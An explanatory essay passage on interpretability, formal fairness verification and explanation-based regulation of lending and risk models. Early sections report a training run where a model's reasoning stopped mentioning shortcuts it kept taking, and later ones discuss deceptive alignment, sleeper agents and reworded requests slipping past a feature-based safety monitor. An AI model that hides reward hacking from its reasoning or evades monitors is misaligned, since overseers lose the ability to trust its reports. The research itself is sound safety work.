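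Google reported a clear example of reasoning that became less informative during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that the run was small and not part of any production model.

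During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

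In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The result shows what this kind of training can do, but it doesn't measure how often the models people use give misleading reasons. But at the start of the run, the model already left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned. Someone reading only its reasoning would have missed those too, and Google could count them only by examining the solutions.

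Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning better than others. Cheng reports that in October 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was still better at this than any current model, and that nobody had known because the test did not exist when Google released the model. This ability makes a model's written reasoning weaker evidence that nothing important is missing, though it does not show that the model hides its reasons.

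## What can be proved from an explanation

A post-hoc explanation or a language model's written reasoning may differ from what the model did, so neither is a safe basis for a proof. With an interpretable model, people read the model itself. For example, the three-rule list that Rudin compares with COMPAS is short enough to check completely by hand.

### Checking all 18 cases

The list distinguishes three age bands, two sexes and three bands of prior offences, which makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. It treats everyone in the same combination alike, so 18 checks cover every adult it could score.

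| | 0 or 1 priors | 2 or 3 priors | More than 3 priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 18 to 20 | Arrest | Arrest | Arrest |
| Women, 18 to 20 | No arrest | No arrest | Arrest |
| Men, 21 to 23 | No arrest | Arrest | Arrest |
| Women, 21 to 23 | No arrest | Arrest | Arrest |
| Men, 24 or over | No arrest | No arrest | Arrest |
| Women, 24 or over | No arrest | No arrest | Arrest |

In every row, more priors either leave the prediction unchanged or change it from "no arrest" to "arrest". The rows for men and women differ only for people aged 18 to 20 with three priors or fewer. Race is not an input, so two people of different races with the same age, sex and priors always get the same prediction. These guarantees hold in any county and any year, as long as the software applies the list as written.

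The table can also disprove a claim about the list, such as that growing older never raises its prediction. For a woman with two priors, the list predicts no arrest at age 20, an arrest at 21, and no arrest at 24.

None of this shows how often the list is right. Its accuracy is

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₈a₁₈,

where w is the share of people who fall into each case and a is the share of them whose outcome matches the prediction. Both numbers come from the population, and the list contains neither.

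Whether the list's error rates are equal across groups also depends on the population. Take two invented groups of 1,000 people, all aged 24 or over. In both groups, 60% of people with more than three priors are arrested again, as are 30% of the rest. The only difference is that 200 people in group A have more than three priors, compared with 400 in group B. The list wrongly predicts an arrest for 80 of the 640 people in group A who are not arrested again, or 12.5%. In group B it does so for 160 of 580, or 28%. Its accuracy is almost the same in both groups, at 68% and 66%, and everything the table proves is true of both.

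### Asking a solver about larger models

A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible cases, which a computer can check quickly, but a model with 60 has more than a billion billion. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a system meets a precisely stated requirement without running every case.

Much of this work concerns individual fairness, defined here as always giving the same decision to two people who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) checks this by giving a solver two copies of a neural network. The solver searches for a counterexample: two people who differ only in the protected characteristic but get different decisions. If it proves that none exists, the proof is a certificate that the network is fair in this sense. If time runs out first, the answer is unknown. A developer can ask for a stronger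 certificate, for example one that also covers pairs whose ages differ by up to five years.

Each neuron in these networks either passes on a positive signal or outputs zero, so with n neurons the solver may have to consider up to 2ⁿ combinations. Fairify therefore divides the possible applicants into smaller regions and, within each region, removes the neurons that never switch on.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) speeds up the task by calculating ranges of outputs instead of exact values. In its small hiring example, applicants have an interview score from 1 to 5 and up to five years' experience, which gives 30 pairs of a man and a woman. The ranges are too wide to settle all 30 pairs at once, so the program divides them into smaller groups. It proves that the network treats the man and the woman equally in all 12 pairs with a score of 4 or 5, then proves the same for the six pairs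 with a score of 3, and keeps dividing the rest.

FairQuant was tested on 32 networks. The largest had 10,000 hidden neurons and predicted reoffending from six inputs. In 101 seconds, FairQuant proved that switching a person's race between white and non-white made no difference to the prediction for 97.6% of possible inputs and changed it for the other 2.4%. Fairify ran out of memory on the same network. Smaller networks can be harder to certify. FairQuant spent about four minutes on a network that predicted income, with 128 hidden neurons and 13 inputs, and could certify only 19% of the inputs. It found counterexamples in all 32 networks, so none was fair to every possible person.

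These percentages are shares of all possible inputs, whether or not they describe real people. FairQuant certified 58% of the more than 435 trillion different inputs that one network for German loans could receive. The certified share of actual applicants could be much higher or lower.

A network can also score well without being useful. The two German loan networks with the highest certified shares, both above 99.6%, were right about 71% and 69% of the time, while approving everyone would be right about 70% of the time. A network that approved everyone would satisfy individual fairness perfectly. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) point out that a network that never received the protected characteristic would also satisfy it perfectly, and they therefore consider this kind of fairness insufficient.

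Newer tools have made such checks easier to run. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) includes individual fairness in a general verification program and gives credit approval as one use. For networks too large for exact proof, the program can test samples of inputs and give a probabilistic guarantee. A certificate doesn't make an unfair model fairer, so *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) proposes training networks to be certifiably fair from the start.

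Nobody has to understand a network to verify it in this way. The solver needs the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, but not an explanation. A lender could therefore obtain a guarantee about a model that is too complicated to follow. If the owner keeps the model secret, outsiders cannot run the check, and a LIME or SHAP explanation would not give them the weights.

### What a proof must assume about the population

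Proving that a model approves two groups at similar rates requires a description of who applies. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) gives this description as a "population model", a short program that generates imaginary applicants.

Researchers used a tool called FairSquare to check an example hiring rule. Under the rule, an employer hires anyone from one of the five top-ranked colleges, and anyone else with enough years of experience for their college's rank. The rule doesn't use ethnicity, but in the researchers' model of the applicant population, minority applicants tend to come from colleges ranked five places lower than other applicants' colleges. FairSquare proved that the rule hired minority applicants at less than 90% of the rate for everyone else. When the researchers made experience count five times as much, FairSquare proved that the ratio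 was above 90%.

FairSquare calculates a lower and an upper limit for each of these rates, rather than an exact value. It divides the possible applicants into blocks, finds blocks in which everyone gets the same decision, and adds up how common those blocks are. The limits move closer together as it covers more blocks. Suppose a lender's approval rate lies between 62% and 65% for women and between 74% and 76% for men. The women's rate must then be at least 62/76, or about 82%, of the men's. If the law required at least 80%, the program could stop there.

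FairSquare solved 32 of 39 problems about salary decisions. None of the decision trees used sex as an input, yet several, with their rules unchanged, were fair to women under one population model and unfair under another.

FairSquare could handle only tiny networks. The ones it solved had two inputs and at most two hidden neurons. Boetius and colleagues later took less than a minute to solve problems that FairSquare could not finish in 15 minutes. Another approach, sampling, is to draw many imaginary applicants at random and count the model's decisions. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) concedes that FairSquare's guarantees are stronger in theory, because a sampling method has a small chance of giving the wrong answer. But sampling requires only the ability to run the model, not access to its weights.

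A lender that could choose its own population model might pick one under which it passed. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) suggests that a government agency could publish a model based on census data, which organisations making important decisions would have to use. This would prevent the most obvious abuse, but a bank's applicants may differ greatly from the country's population as a whole.

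Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, try to make the proof less dependent on one population. They found that group fairness measures could change sharply when they drew a new sample of 1,000 people, even with the same model. Their method certifies the worst result across all populations within a chosen distance of the data. It allows people's characteristics to shift, but assumes that the size of each group and the share with each outcome stay fixed. If one group began to default more often after a recession, the certificate would no longer apply. The method also assumes the recorded outcomes are correct, so it does not protect against bad labels like those in the study of "criminal" faces.

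*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) deals with a different change, in the relative sizes of the protected groups. It aims for a guarantee that holds for every mix of groups, so nobody would have to know the mix of applicants in advance. Each of these methods replaces one assumption about the population with a weaker one, and someone still has to check that the weaker assumption holds.

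### How understanding can shorten a proof

A solver can prove properties of a network without an explanation of how the network works, but the computation required grows quickly with the network's size. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such an explanation could reduce that computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and internal signals, what procedure it follows.

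Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. The researchers examined the weights and found that the networks assigned more attention to larger numbers, then copied whichever number got the most. Raising a number by one multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4.

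The longest proof runs the network on every sequence, without using this mechanism. A shorter one uses the way the network combines its parts to show that if the network is right about certain simple sequences, with no more than three different numbers each, it must also be right about more varied sequences made from the same numbers. The shortest proofs also use the finding about attention, which makes it possible to handle many sequences as a group and assume the worst case for each group.

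| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

All three rows describe the same networks, which are right 99.92% of the time. The lower figures are the minimum accuracy that the proofs guarantee. The last proof takes about a sixteenth of the work of the one above it, but proves an accuracy 25 percentage points lower.

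Part of that loss comes from combining worst cases that cannot happen together. Suppose one part of the network performs worst when the largest number is 5, and another when it is 60. A crude proof adds the errors from both cases, although a sequence has only one largest number. A correction for this kind of mistake raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computing.

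The rest comes mainly from small irregularities in the weights, which the explanation leaves out. The proof has to assume that they do as much harm as possible. In practice they mostly have very little effect, but the researchers had no short proof of this. When they approximated several parts of the network separately, the possible errors multiplied until the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

Compact proofs have an advantage over ordinary explanations because the calculation always uses the network's real weights. A mistaken account of the mechanism makes the guarantee weak, not false. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that followed the supposed mechanism more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends such proofs for grading explanations. A good explanation should allow a short proof with a tight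 guarantee.

The accuracy of these networks can be proved because the researchers defined the population, by deciding that every sequence was equally likely, and because the right answer follows from the four numbers. Nobody can prove the accuracy of the 18-case rule list, since no calculation from a man's age and criminal record will show whether the police will arrest him next year.

### Attempts to extend the method

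*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues explained in more detail how small networks perform a kind of abstract arithmetic, which gave them a tighter guarantee without a longer proof. However, people had to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. The 2026 paper shows how a program could in principle construct such a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in all of a network's layers as a combination of recognisable features.

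The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They could give a meaningful bound for some individual layers, but the bound for the whole model was so loose that it guaranteed nothing. The reason is visible in the formula for the error after layer l:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + tₗ.

Here εₗ₋₁ is the largest possible error from the layers before, Kₗ is the most layer l can magnify that error, and tₗ is the error the layer adds. Suppose each layer can double the error and adds 0.01. After ten layers, the upper bound on the error is 10.23, more than a thousand times what any single layer added. The true error may be tiny, but the proof shows only that it is no more than 10.23.

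*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines a related weakness in a common way of interpreting language models, which is to train a simpler stand-in for one of the model's layers and read the stand-in's features. In one example, a sentence about growing a pathogen activated features related to pathogens, but after a slight rewording that kept the meaning, the strongest features concerned workplace culture. A safety monitor that relied on those features would have blocked the first version and allowed the second.

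They looked for such changes in five families of small models. Averaged over layers, replacing one word with a synonym could leave as few as about 11 of the 20 strongest features in place for the least stable stand-in, and about 18 for the most stable. They then used a verifier to prove a limit on how far a stand-in could depart from the real layer under any rewording in a defined set. Training a stand-in for one layer of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with this test in mind reduced the limit by about 90%.

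Even so, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features. The stand-in was probably not the only reason the number was so low, since GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed after 21% of the single-synonym replacements. The verifier also can't yet handle a whole model, so each guarantee covers one layer.

### How far this reaches for the most capable models

GPT-2 is far smaller than a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its time), but neither can be tested on every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 words. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it the "interpretability gap", and warn that it may widen as models grow.

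The case for using interpretability as a safety test is that a model may behave well in other tests for the wrong reasons. Barez and colleagues argue that the usual tests and training are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. If the model can detect when it is being tested, more tests of the same kind will not help, but its internal activity might reveal the deception. *Interactions between crosscoder features* provides some early evidence for this. It found unusual patterns in "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger, although the researchers already knew that these models had a hidden behaviour to look for.

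Finding no sign of a fault is much weaker evidence, because the fault may lie in the part of the model that nobody has explained. Even a proof of high average accuracy would not rule it out. The proof that the small transformers were right at least 95.3% of the time allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. A much higher proven accuracy would still allow a fault that appeared only after one rare phrase. Ruling out such a fault would take a proof about the worst case, like the proof that more priors never lower the rule list's prediction. Nobody has a comparable proof for a whole frontier model.

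Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures. They say one risk of relying on these methods is that a partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence.

A regulator could respond by requiring developers of more capable models to show a better understanding of them. This would be stricter than Rudin's mandate. It might block frontier models, which the mandate would permit because they usually have no interpretable alternative.

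The rule would need a way to measure understanding. One possible measure, from work on compact proofs, is how much performance a developer can prove with a given amount of computing. At present, a model with 33 million parameters would score zero, so applying the rule strictly would stop the development of every large language model. A more practical version might require developers to predict from a model's internal workings how it will behave in new situations, and then check the predictions. That would show some understanding, but it would be a performance test of the explanation, not a proof.

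Interpretability could still contribute to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might use interpretability to support a limited claim, for example that a monitor recognises requests for help with growing pathogens. The developer would have to state which requests the claim covers, measure how many the monitor misses, and show that it still recognises reworded requests.

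## Whether explanations can show that a system is fair

Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least £30,000 a year and refuses everyone else. This rule can be understood without LIME, SHAP or a solver, and the lender can give every refused applicant a complete and exactly true explanation. The invented figures below cover 1,000 applicants in two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
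| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay | 400 | 300 |
| Would repay, approved | 360 | 210 |
| Would default, approved | 20 | 40 |
| **Approval rate** | 76% | 50% |
| **Reliable borrowers refused** | 10% | 30% |

The lender refuses reliable borrowers in group B three times as often as those in group A. Someone who read all 370 refusal letters would not find this out, because every letter gives the same true reason and none records the applicant's group or whether they would have repaid.

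Part of the gap in approval rates arises because fewer people in group B would repay. That difference in repayment cannot explain the gap between 10% and 30%, because those figures cover only people who would repay. The rule also approves one in five of the people who would default in each group, so a lender that wanted to look fair could publish only that figure.

### Testing outcomes instead of inputs

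Fair lending law has traditionally tried to prevent discrimination by controlling what lenders may consider. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) argues that this no longer works. Gillis used mortgage records to simulate how an algorithm would price loans, and concluded that removing race from the inputs does not ensure that the algorithm ignores it. A postcode is the most obvious clue to a borrower's race, but a model with hundreds of inputs might also make a good guess by combining many that look unrelated to race.

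A regulator could instead allow only an approved set of inputs. Gillis objects that this could entrench existing disadvantages and greatly reduce accuracy. The income rule illustrates how disadvantages could be entrenched, since any approved set for lending would surely include income.

Gillis would have regulators look at outcomes, asking whether similarly situated borrowers get similar terms and whether a new pricing method widens or narrows the differences between groups. *Big Data and Discrimination*, an earlier paper by Gillis and Jann Spiess, explains why algorithms make this easier. A regulator can run an algorithm on a thousand hypothetical loans before the lender uses it, but cannot get a loan officer to price that many consistently. If every lender's algorithm prices the same loans, the regulator can also compare lenders without differences in their customers distorting the results.

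Whether the income rule passes depends on what "similarly situated" means. The rule passes if the term means having the same income, because it treats everyone with the same income alike, but fails if the term means being equally likely to repay. Regulators who test outcomes still have to decide which differences between people should count.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, would keep the scrutiny of inputs but make it statistical. Their test is meant to catch inputs that penalise members of a protected group who are otherwise qualified. For a lender, the legitimate qualification is the ability to repay, so the test can be written as

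income = a + b × (ability to repay) + e,

where e is the part of income that has nothing to do with repayment. If e tends to be lower in group B, income fails the test. It would fail here, since reliable borrowers in group B fall below £30,000 three times as often as those in group A. But running the test takes the same data as outcome testing, namely who belongs to which group and who repaid. An explanation that names income as the reason for a refusal contains neither.

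### What a difference in outcomes leaves open

The gap between 10% and 30% could have any of several causes. Employers may pay members of group B less for the same work. In that case the unfairness began with the employers, and people could reasonably disagree about how much the lender should do to offset it. Or many members of group B may be self-employed, and the lender's form may count only wages, which the lender could fix. Or group B may include more students, who earn little now but will earn enough to repay, and the lender could ask about future earnings.

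Mukundan and colleagues describe the general problem. Let o be everything in the records and z a hidden cause. The probability of the two together is p(o) × q(z | o), where q is an account of the hidden cause given the records. We can learn only p from the records. Every possible q fits them equally well, so collecting more records of the same kind cannot show which one is right. The lender would need a different kind of evidence, such as tax returns that show income from self-employment. Investigators could use an explanation of the model to see that they should start with income, but the explanation would be identical in all three cases.

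American law did not treat a gap between groups as proof of discrimination, even when it recognised disparate impact in all lending. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, a lender could defend a practice that met a legitimate business need, unless the lender could reasonably have met that need just as well in a way that affected the groups less unequally.

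Suppose the lender tries a rule based on income after rent. It still approves one in five would-be defaulters in each group, but it approves 350 of the 400 reliable borrowers in group A and 255 of the 300 in group B. That makes 605 good loans instead of 570, and the share of reliable borrowers refused in group B falls from 30% to 15%. The lender would struggle to justify keeping the old rule. But someone had to build and test a second rule to discover this, because no explanation of the first would have shown it.

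### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about outcome testing began in May 2016, when ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County. Northpointe, now called equivant, replied that summer with different measures of the same scores. The percentages below use ProPublica's counts of defendants over two years and treat medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

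| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to get a medium or high score. Northpointe answered that such a score meant nearly the same thing for both races, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one reoffended.

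Both were right about the numbers, and a formula that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 shows why the two kinds of equality conflict. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of people flagged as risky who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders the score misses. The share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags is then

p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m).

Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people a score flags reoffend, and the score misses 30% of those who reoffend. If half of the first group reoffends but only 40% of the second does, the score wrongly flags 47% of non-reoffenders in the first group and 31% in the second. Small improvements to the score cannot remove this difference, because it follows from the groups' different reoffending rates. Unless the score flags nobody, all three measures can be equal across the groups only if the groups reoffend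 at the same rate or everyone the score flags reoffends. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cite related theorems showing that equal rates of positive decisions, equal error rates and equally reliable probabilities cannot all hold when the groups' underlying rates differ.

The same conflict arises with the income rule. Suppose the lender lowers the income limit for group B alone, until it approves 270 of the group's 300 reliable borrowers and 100 of its 200 would-be defaulters. The lender now refuses 10% of reliable borrowers in both groups, and its overall approval rates are close, at 76% for group A and 74% for group B. But it approves 20% of would-be defaulters in group A and 50% in group B, and 27% of its loans to group B default, compared with 5% in group A. It also treats two people with the same income differently because of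 their group, which American lending law forbids.

Publishing the COMPAS formula would not have settled the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, who disagreed about which mistakes matter most. People can only settle that by arguing about the harm each mistake does. The three-rule list that Rudin offers in place of COMPAS is completely readable, yet it makes the same pattern of mistakes.

Neither side's measures could correct the faults in the data. Barenstein's work on ProPublica's files suggests that the files overstated how many people reoffended, which affects Northpointe's 63% and 59% more than ProPublica's error rates. Mukundan and colleagues also point out that arrest records reflect surveillance and detection as well as offending. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and every other figure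 in the table is distorted too.

### How simplifying a model can add to inequality

Removing details to make a model readable can affect fairness, as Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan prove under a few assumptions in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019). They assume that once a person's characteristics are known, their group makes no difference to their chance of a good outcome. They also assume that characteristics associated with worse outcomes are relatively more common in the disadvantaged group. A simple model ignores some characteristics, sorts people into cells by the rest, and gives everyone in a cell that cell's average score. The decision-maker then accepts people with the highest scores first until the places run out.

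Suppose a lender has money for 200 loans and 400 applicants with no credit history, 200 in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, applicants who have always paid their rent on time have an 80% chance of repaying, and the others have a 40% chance. Group A has 100 applicants who have always paid on time, and group B has 50. A simple model that ignores rent gives everyone the same 55% chance, so the lender picks 200 people at random. On average, 100 of the loans go to group B and 110 of the 200 borrowers repay.

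Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple model there is a more complicated one that is both more accurate and more equal. Here, the lender could first approve the 50 people in group B with good rent records, then choose the other 150 at random from everyone else. Group B would get about 114 loans, and about 117 borrowers would repay.

The theorem does not guarantee that the lender would choose that model. If the lender used rent records for everyone, it would approve all 150 people with good records and draw the last 50 at random from the rest. About 140 borrowers would repay, but group B would get only 80 loans. Here the most accurate model is less equal than the simple one. The model that improves both accuracy and equality uses group membership, which a lender in the United States is not allowed to do.

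Their other result is more worrying for anyone who wants short rules, because it shows that simplifying a model can give a lender a new reason to discriminate. When the model ignores rent, the average chance of repaying is 60% in group A and 50% in group B, so a lender that knows people's groups can predict better by giving everyone in group B a lower score, including the 50 with perfect records. When the model includes rent, knowing the group does not improve the predictions. If the law bars the lender from using group membership, it may use postcodes instead.

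These results apply to models that discard relevant information, so they are a stronger objection to very short rule lists than to interpretable models in general. An Explainable Boosting Machine, for example, could include a curve for rent and remain readable. The results do show a weakness in Rudin's mandate. It compares the models' overall performance, but two models can be equally accurate overall while one makes far more of its mistakes in group B.

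### A regulator who sees only a summary

A regulator might allow a complex model but control it through an explanation. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) models this as a game between a lender and a regulator. The lender wants the most accurate predictions it can get. The regulator also values accuracy but wants a smaller gap between groups. The regulator cannot process the lender's whole model, so it sees only a summary, a linear formula in a few variables fitted to the model's outputs. It sets the coefficients this summary must have, and the lender may use any model whose summary has those coefficients.

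The lender's best response is

f(x) = x_S · β + r(x),

where x_S stands for the variables in the summary, β for the coefficients the regulator has chosen, and r(x) for everything else in the model the lender would have built anyway. The regulator has complete control over the part it can see and none over r(x).

In one of the paper's examples, a company lets a manager score job applicants with an algorithm based on whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their employment. If the company sees only how the score varies with degrees, it can control that, but the algorithm can still penalise gaps. The scores will then still favour men if women have more gaps. A summary of how the score varies with gaps would let the company deal with the problem.

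In the example, most explanation tools would report the wrong variable, the degree, because it accounts for most of the score's variation. Blattner and colleagues prove that a regulator worried about a gap between groups should ask about the variables that best predict which group someone belongs to, even if they matter little to the score overall. They call a tool that reports these variables a targeted explainer.

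It helps to see what the regulator is aiming for. Let g(x) be the chance that someone with data x belongs to the majority, ḡ the majority's share of all applicants, and λ the weight the regulator puts on the gap. If f* is the most accurate score, the regulator's ideal score is

f*(x) − λ × (g(x) − ḡ) / (2ḡ(1 − ḡ)).

Suppose half of all applicants belong to the majority and λ is 0.1. An applicant whose data suggest an 80% chance of being in the majority would lose six percentage points from her predicted chance of repaying, and one with a 20% chance would gain six points. The regulator gives up some accuracy to narrow the gap.

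The regulator does better by permitting complex models and constraining the summary if a few variables capture the difference between the lender's and the regulator's ideal scores better than they capture the regulator's ideal score. Otherwise, it does better by requiring a simple model that it can control completely.

Blattner and colleagues tested this on a sample of about 300,000 American credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. Their imaginary lender predicted default with a model built from decision trees, using more than 500 inputs. Without constraints, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve applicants outside minority groups than applicants in them. The gap fell to 0.9 points when the regulator constrained a general explanation of the model, and almost to zero when it constrained a targeted one. Predictions remained good in both cases. Forcing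 the lender to use a simple linear model reduced the gap only to 3.5 points and made the predictions considerably worse.

The approval gap shrank because the regulator dictated the form of the explanation. Merely publishing the same summary would have left the lender's model unchanged. Closing the approval gap also does not equalise the groups' error rates, some of which will usually differ if the groups repay at different rates.

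The comparison puts interpretable models at a disadvantage, because the simple model was a linear regression on a few variables. An Explainable Boosting Machine predicted much better than a linear model on the lending tasks described earlier, but this experiment doesn't show how large its approval gap would have been. Blattner and colleagues also assume that the regulator knows how all the data are distributed, including how each variable relates to group membership. In practice, an American credit card company is usually not allowed to ask applicants their race, so someone would have to estimate it, for example from names and addresses.

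In an earlier draft of the same paper, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue that regulators should not skip explanations and rely only on fining lenders whose approvals turn out unequal. If applicants from one group become riskier after the lender has built its model, the gap in approvals may widen even if the model stays the same. A lender that expects to be fined for this has a reason to build an overcautious model, such as one that rejects good applicants from one group in case applicants from another become riskier. The 2024 version suggests combining constraints on explanations before a model goes into use with penalties for bad results afterwards.

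### Claims that explanations make AI fairer

Researchers often claim that explanations promote fairness but don't specify how. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues reviewed 175 articles for *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024) and sorted the claims into seven kinds. They found many of the claims vague or poorly matched to what explanation methods can do. Some are about whether an explanation makes people feel that a system is fair, which is a doubtful benefit if the system is unfair.

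A more practical claim is that explanations help lenders find the source of a gap and remove it. FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, including Blattner and Spiess, tested open-source explanation tools and tools from seven companies on credit models (*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, first published in 2022). Some of the tools reliably identified important inputs, but no single tool was best at everything. Dropping the inputs that seemed to drive a gap was a poor way to reduce it, and automated searches through many alternative models worked better.

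This makes sense if the inputs are correlated. If a lender removes income from a model, the model may rely on job title and postcode instead, so the gap stays about the same and the predictions get worse. An explanation can help the lender decide where to look, but the lender still has to build the alternatives and compare their outcomes, as with the rule based on income after rent.

Dishonest lenders can also use explanations to hide discrimination. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that detected the artificial applicants that LIME and some versions of SHAP rely on. The models gave unbiased answers for those applicants but still discriminated by race or sex among real people, so the explanations showed a harmless input as the basis for the decisions. Lenders would find it much harder to cheat outcome testing on real applicants this way, because they would have to change their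 actual decisions.

Popoola and Sheppard conclude from their survey of more than 300 publications that post-hoc methods, which explain a model's existing decisions, are "structurally incapable" of certifying that the model reasons about different groups in the same way. They argue that certifying this requires knowledge of cause and effect, which such explanations cannot establish without further assumptions. The conclusion is sound for an outsider who has only the explanations. A regulator with access to the model's weights can do more, since a solver can sometimes prove that changing a person's recorded race would never change the decision.

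### Groups that get worse explanations

An explanation method may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose a lender explains its black box with a simpler model that agrees with it on 91% of decisions, a rate known as the explanation's fidelity. Among 10,000 applicants, 8,000 belong to group A, where the two models agree 95% of the time, and 2,000 to group B, where they agree 75% of the time. The explanation is wrong for 400 people in group A and 500 in group B, although group B is a quarter of the size. The overall rate doesn't show this difference, so a lender that reports fidelity should report it for each group.

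*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) cites an audit by Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues that found differences of this kind. The audit examined LIME-based explanations in finance, healthcare, university admissions and criminal justice, and their fidelity differed substantially between protected groups. People in the group with less faithful explanations would be more likely to act on misleading advice and be refused again, as Steve was in the earlier example.

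Popoola and Sheppard examine a different kind of inequality, in which the explanation may be accurate but the model weighs the same facts differently for each group. In their example, a lender approves two applicants who are identical except for their group. The model counts one applicant's debts against her more heavily and gives the other more credit for his income. Comparing approvals would not reveal this difference, since both got the loan. But if each later took on more debt, the first might be refused and the second approved. An explanation that is faithful to the model can show this unequal treatment when a test of current outcomes misses it.

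They would require explanations for people with the same relevant data to follow the same distribution in every group. As with Gillis's "similarly situated" borrowers, someone has to decide which data are relevant. If income is included, a model could meet the requirement and still be as unequal as the income rule.

In Veldanda's own experiment, five language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to justify decisions they were given in hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each of the 80 decision descriptions had two versions that differed only in the person's name or another sign of their group. The explanations for the two versions differed on average by 30 words in length and two school grades in reading level.

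Veldanda reports statistically significant disparities on all eight measures. This is weak evidence that any group fared worse, because the test used the absolute difference within each pair, which can never be negative. If one explanation has 100 words and the other 110, the difference counts as ten words whichever group got the longer one. Changing a name to another from the same group would probably alter the wording too, so an experiment would need such pairs for comparison. When Veldanda looked at the direction of the differences, different groups did worse on different measures, with no uniform pattern of harm.

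The choice of model mattered in the experiment, as the differences in length were 5.9 times as large for Qwen3 32B as for Llama 3.3 70B. Instructing two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain every case with equal care, had no significant effect on differences in style. A lender that uses a language model to write refusal letters would therefore need to compare the letters across groups rather than rely on an instruction to treat everyone alike.

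### Fair lending law in the United States since July 2026

Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit discrimination, no longer recognises disparate impact, which it had recognised since 1977 under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, published the change on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July.

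CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases the change on the wording of the Act, where the bureau finds no language about the effects of a practice. The old rule relied instead on congressional reports, such as a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws on employment, age discrimination and housing, but it has never decided whether the credit law allows them.

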